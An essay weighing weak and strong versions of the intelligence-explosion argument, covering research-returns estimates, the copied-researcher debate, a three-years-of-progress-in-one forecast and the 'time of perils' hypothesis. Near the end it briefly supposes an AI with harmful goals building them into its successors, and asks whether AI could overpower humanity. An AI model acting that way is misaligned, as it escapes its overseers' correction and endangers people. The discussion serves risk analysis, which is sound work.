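In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give an argument that can work without the loop of AI improving AI, as long as people keep making more chips and better software. They estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. If human labour grows by 4% a year, AI labour growing 500 times as fast would increase by 2,000%, or 21-fold, each year. Starting at 1% of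 human labour, it would overtake human labour in about 18 months, and a year later the total would be 11 times as large.

| Version | Where it starts | What happens next | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine that far surpasses every human intellectually | Each machine designs a better one | Human intelligence is far behind |
| Chalmers | AI more intelligent than any human | Each generation keeps up a proportionate gain | AI is as far above humans as humans are above mice |
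| The version Thorstad attacks | AI that improves itself | Growth accelerates for a long time | AI is orders of magnitude beyond people, and their fate depends on how they deal with it |
| Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, general definition | AI that can contribute to AI research | Technology progresses rapidly | The definition sets no level |
| Davidson and Houlden, forecast | AI that can do all AI research | Over three years of AI progress in one | The forecast needs no particular level |
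| MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI labour that rivals human research labour | Total research effort grows far faster | A century of technological progress in under a decade |

The case for a burst of progress needs only three premises:

1. AI will be able to do most AI research.
2. It will then supply much more research labour than people do now.
3. The extra labour will make AI progress several times faster for at least a year or so.

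An explosion of the kind Thorstad attacks needs two more:

4. Each improvement will speed up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find.
5. This will continue until AI is far beyond the human level.

Thorstad's objections about falling research productivity and sustained growth are mostly about premises 4 and 5. Someone who rejects those two premises can still accept the first three.

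### Is the weak version a retreat?

Thorstad criticizes this kind of reformulation in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast interview recorded in October 2025. He describes a "weak singularity hypothesis" in which AI improves, but not necessarily at an accelerating rate, and reaches human-level generality without becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this "an entirely different claim" and thinks people use the word "weak" to abandon what they used to say. As evidence, he points out that they don't cite anyone for the definition, though he doesn't name the people he has in mind.

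*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguished a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in a finite time. The weak singularity is about the level AI reaches, not how quickly it gets there, so it isn't really an earlier version of a claim about a burst of progress.

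Chalmers's argument is a better precedent for dropping the acceleration assumption. His conclusion can follow from ordinary exponential growth, for example if every generation of machines takes the same time and is 10% better than the last. But he expected AI to become enormously more intelligent than people, so his argument isn't a precedent for lowering the end point. Riley Harris, in a summary of Thorstad's paper, describes a more modest end point, a system that could be much smarter than the average human.

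Thorstad is right that the claim has changed and that defending the new claim does not defend the old one. But people should revise their claims when they meet good objections, and doing so is a problem only if they keep the old conclusions.

In the interview, he also expresses some sympathy with the complaint that nobody can say what intelligence is. He doesn't think this defeats the argument, because advocates can restate the argument in terms of a large collection of reasoning tests. He acknowledges that some researchers have answered him with their own growth models.

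### Estimating the returns to software research

Those models are attempts to support premise 4. In Jones's growth equation, the premise is true if λ, which describes how much extra labour helps, is greater than β, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers therefore estimate λ/β, which we can call the returns ratio. (Many of them write it as r, but it isn't the exponent r in the growth equation. The threshold is 1 for both.)

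Suppose researchers double their effort every year. If the returns ratio is 0.83, the efficiency of their software will eventually grow 1.78-fold a year. Now suppose the software does the research. A 1.78-fold rise in efficiency supplies only 1.78 times as much labour, less than the doubling needed to keep up the pace, so progress slows. With a ratio of 1.2, the same doubling of effort produces a 2.3-fold rise, and progress speeds up.

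The figure of 0.83 is Epoch AI's estimate for the chess program Stockfish, from *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. Chess has unusually good data because Stockfish's developers estimate how many Elo points each improvement adds. Epoch AI converts these points into the amount of extra computing that would have had the same effect, and it measures research effort by the number of tests that the project runs on proposed changes. The standard error is 0.15, so the 95% range is roughly 0.54 to 1.12, which includes the threshold. The number of tests is also a slightly odd measure of research labour, since it may reflect how much computing was available as well as how much thinking the developers did.

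Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources) and programs that solve logical puzzles. Its median estimates of the ratio were above 1 in all four, but none significantly. For each field it had only one figure for progress, an average growth rate over several years, and it measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. It puts more weight on chess, where the data are better, but still thinks it very plausible that the ratio for software is above 1. For the whole US economy, its median estimate is only about 0.25.

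Results like these depend a lot on the method. When Kirk-Giannini posted *Rebooting the Singularity* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter noticed that the draft gave a ratio of 1.51 for linear programming, while the source appeared to give a median of 1.077. Kirk-Giannini replied that the paper was meant to use figures from a simpler calculation in the same source, which he trusted more because it depended less on the choice of model. He agreed that two other numbers were wrong, including the bottom of a 90% range, which should have been 0.82 instead of 0.082.

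Both figures for linear programming are above 1, but they imply quite different rates of acceleration. If λ is 0.6, each tenfold rise in efficiency makes progress about 10% faster with a ratio of 1.077 and about 60% faster with a ratio of 1.51.

The data also don't account for how better hardware helps software researchers. Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster chips let researchers try more complicated ideas. If so, the estimates overstate how much progress researchers could make without better chips, as they would have to in a software explosion.

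Another difficulty is that the threshold of 1 applies only to how efficiently AI systems use computing when they *run*, since that determines how many AI researchers the chips can support. Epoch AI's figures for computer vision measure the computing needed to *train* a system, and its figures for reinforcement learning measure how much experience a system needs. Improvements in these are useful but don't directly provide more researchers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adds that many estimates assume software has improved at a steady rate, so they could miss a recent acceleration.

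The evidence both for and against premise 4 is therefore weak. Falling research productivity is compatible with a returns ratio above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, which measured the feedback more directly, gave a result below the threshold.

### Hiring a thousand Avas

All these estimates are based on human researchers, so applying them to AI assumes that AI researchers are similar. The draft of *Rebooting the Singularity* assumed by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for better software. The forum commenter objected that each AI would be a clone, whereas a new human colleague brings different ideas and training. Doubling a chatbot's thinking time also doesn't make its answers twice as good.

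Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment. Ava is a talented researcher at a leading AI company, which can either make copies of her or hire more people. The copies start out with the same ideas, but they can retrain and work on different problems. New hires will be more varied, but because the company hires the best people first, their average ability will fall as it hires more. He concluded that copying an AI researcher wouldn't be much of a disadvantage.

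The commenter agreed that a few extra Avas would be useful, but thought that a large company made up entirely of Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with nobody to notice her mistakes. Both points seem right, but they leave open how quickly the benefit of adding copies falls, which matters far more for a million copies than for two or three. We can't learn this from human companies, because none has employed copies of a person.

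Suppose that doubling effective computing power multiplies useful labour by 2^γ (gamma), where γ is 1 if a copy is as useful as the original and lower if groupthink makes copies less useful. Progress then accelerates if γ times the returns ratio is above 1. If the ratio is 1.2, γ has to be above 0.83, so doubling the computing power must produce at least 1.78 times as much useful labour. If the ratio is 1.077, it must produce at least 1.9 times as much. A fairly small amount of groupthink could therefore prevent an explosion, though it wouldn't necessarily prevent a burst.

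### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden's forecast is a good test of how much a burst of progress requires. The result depends mainly on how much research speeds up when AI takes over, the returns ratio, and how far software is from its limits. They also allow for diminishing returns to parallel labour, as when several researchers work on the same problem at once.

The table shows how the first two interact. It gives software progress in the first year after AI takes over, measured in years of progress at the old pace. The simple calculation behind it assumes that λ is 0.6, that software efficiency used to triple every year, that the number of chips stays the same, and that software never reaches a limit. These numbers are illustrative and differ from those behind the 60% forecast.

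| Returns ratio | Research starts 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.83 | 2.5 years | 3.8 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 3.6 years | 7.3 years | Infinite after 11 months |

In nine of the twelve cases, the year brings at least three years of software progress. In three of those nine, the returns ratio is below 1, so research slows down the whole time and there is no intelligence explosion. For example, when the ratio is 0.83 and research starts five times as fast, the first year brings 3.8 years of progress, the second brings 2.5, and the fifth brings 1.2, which is almost back to normal.

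The forecast is harder to meet if "AI progress" includes what new chips would normally contribute. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training computation, which counts both chips and software, has been growing more than tenfold a year, or at least a thousandfold over three years. With no new chips, software would have to provide all of that growth, which would take about 6.3 years at software's previous rate. Only four of the twelve cases reach that much software progress.

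Software cannot improve forever, so the infinity in the last row means that progress continues until something stops it. One limit Ord lists is the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing. If software could become only a hundred times as efficient, about 4.2 years' worth of progress at the old rate would remain, however high the returns ratio was.

The time it takes to train a new model doesn't rule out the forecast. If each round of improvement takes four months, three rounds fit into a year, and each has to deliver a full year's progress. Ord says that Eth and Davidson (2025) considered AI that shortens the rounds by making training faster, although they didn't suggest that this could continue indefinitely.

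The initial speed-up is the most important number in the table and the hardest to estimate. If a shortage of chips for experiments limited it to twofold, even a returns ratio of 1.2 would produce only 2.3 years of progress. No company has yet handed over all its research to AI, so there is no past case to measure. The 60% is therefore an informed judgement about several uncertain quantities, and it is much less reliable than a 60% forecast of rain.

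Thorstad goes further and is reluctant to forecast AI progress at all. In the interview with Into AI Safety, he says that anyone who knew where AI was heading would be trading on Wall Street instead of telling people. He is equally critical of sceptics who say AI will never do something, only for AI to do it six months later. This is good advice about confident predictions, but a company that is about to automate its research has to make some forecast, even if it is that little will change.

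### The objections, one at a time

The table below applies the main objections to the claim that automating AI research would bring three years of AI progress in one.

| Objection | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has no agreed scale | Avoided | If an improvement that used to take three years takes one, it does so on every scale that ranks the systems in the same order. |
| Progress has no agreed meaning | Weakened | Software efficiency has a unit, but people may also want progress in abilities that nobody knows how to test. |
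| Research productivity falls | Weakened | Three years of progress can fit into one while research slows down, if the initial speed-up is large enough. |
| Other inputs are bottlenecks | Still standing | A shortage of chips for experiments could keep the initial speed-up too small. |
| Nobody can predict future knowledge (Popper) | Weakened | The forecast covers a few years' worth of discoveries instead of dozens of generations of machines, but it still assumes that those discoveries exist. |
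| Past trends may not continue | Still standing | The estimates come from human research, and there is no record of what happens when AI does all of it. |
| Evidence can't decide in advance | Weakened | A year after automation, people could check what happened, but the warning would come late. |

The strong version of the argument would fare worse. Falling productivity, for example, would still be a serious objection, because strong growth requires the returns ratio to stay above 1 through a very large increase in capability.

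They would also be worse for a claim about science in general. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at tasks where nobody has a clear way to score the results. Three years of progress in software efficiency might therefore bring much less than three years' worth of progress at tasks such as choosing which scientific questions to study.

### Do the old conclusions still follow?

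Critics can accept all of this and still ask why such a modest claim matters. If people worry about AI because it might become as far above them in intelligence as they are above mice, a good argument for three years of progress in one year doesn't justify that worry.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson think the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk abstract, similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that AI could still improve itself enough in a short time to matter for safety.

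According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the best models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing on difficult science questions, but by early 2025 the best models outscored experts with doctoral training. If AI progress had been three times as fast, that improvement would have taken eight months. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of a meeting of its advisers, and at that speed AI would make 45 days' worth of ordinary progress in that time. A regulator that spent a year writing rules for current models would publish them after three years' worth of ordinary progress.

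Ord gives other reasons to worry about fast progress that don't depend on superintelligence. Automation would probably speed up work on AI's abilities more than work on AI safety. It would also turn a small lead into a large one, because a company six months ahead of its rival would be ahead by 18 months of ordinary progress. And an AI system with harmful goals might build them into its successors. So the weak version still supports some of the old conclusions, such as that companies should test their systems more often and that governments should prepare before AI research is fully automated.

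The weak version of the argument doesn't establish that AI will be able to overpower humanity. Three years of progress could produce a system with that ability, depending on how capable AI was at the start and what defences people had, including other AI systems. Someone who relies on the weak version has to argue about these details, which hardly matter in the strong version because AI is so far ahead.

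Thorstad's best example of a conclusion that the reformulated versions don't support is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which many people use to argue that reducing the risk of human extinction is far more important than anything else. In the form he describes, the hypothesis is that there is a 10 or 20% risk of catastrophe this century, but if humanity survives, the risk will fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low for about a billion years. He says the most popular argument for expecting this fall is that superintelligent AI will protect people from all other threats.

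The value of preventing extinction this century depends heavily on whether the risk falls afterwards. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries. If it were 20% this century and one in 50,000 in each later century, humanity could expect to survive about 40,000 centuries. Preventing extinction this century would therefore be worth about 10,000 times as much in the second case, if we count only how long humanity lasts.

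A year of very fast AI progress is no reason to expect such a fall. AI might still become a reliable protector after decades of slower progress, since the hypothesis depends more on what AI can eventually do than on how fast it gets there. But people who say this need a separate argument that AI will reach that level and make the world safer. As Thorstad says, if they give up the singularity, they have to explain how AI gets these powers.

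He cares about this partly because of money. He says people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have redirected hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, towards AI safety and away from work such as saving lives for $5,000 each. A donor who gave because of the value of the next billion years can't defend the donation with the weak version when someone challenges the strong one.

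A donor could also compare the two causes by counting only people alive today. At $5,000 a life, $100 million saves 20,000 people. Spending it on AI safety would save as many in expectation if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe by one in 400,000, assuming the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. This comparison doesn't assume a singularity or a billion-year future, but it does require evidence that the spending would reduce the risk by that much.
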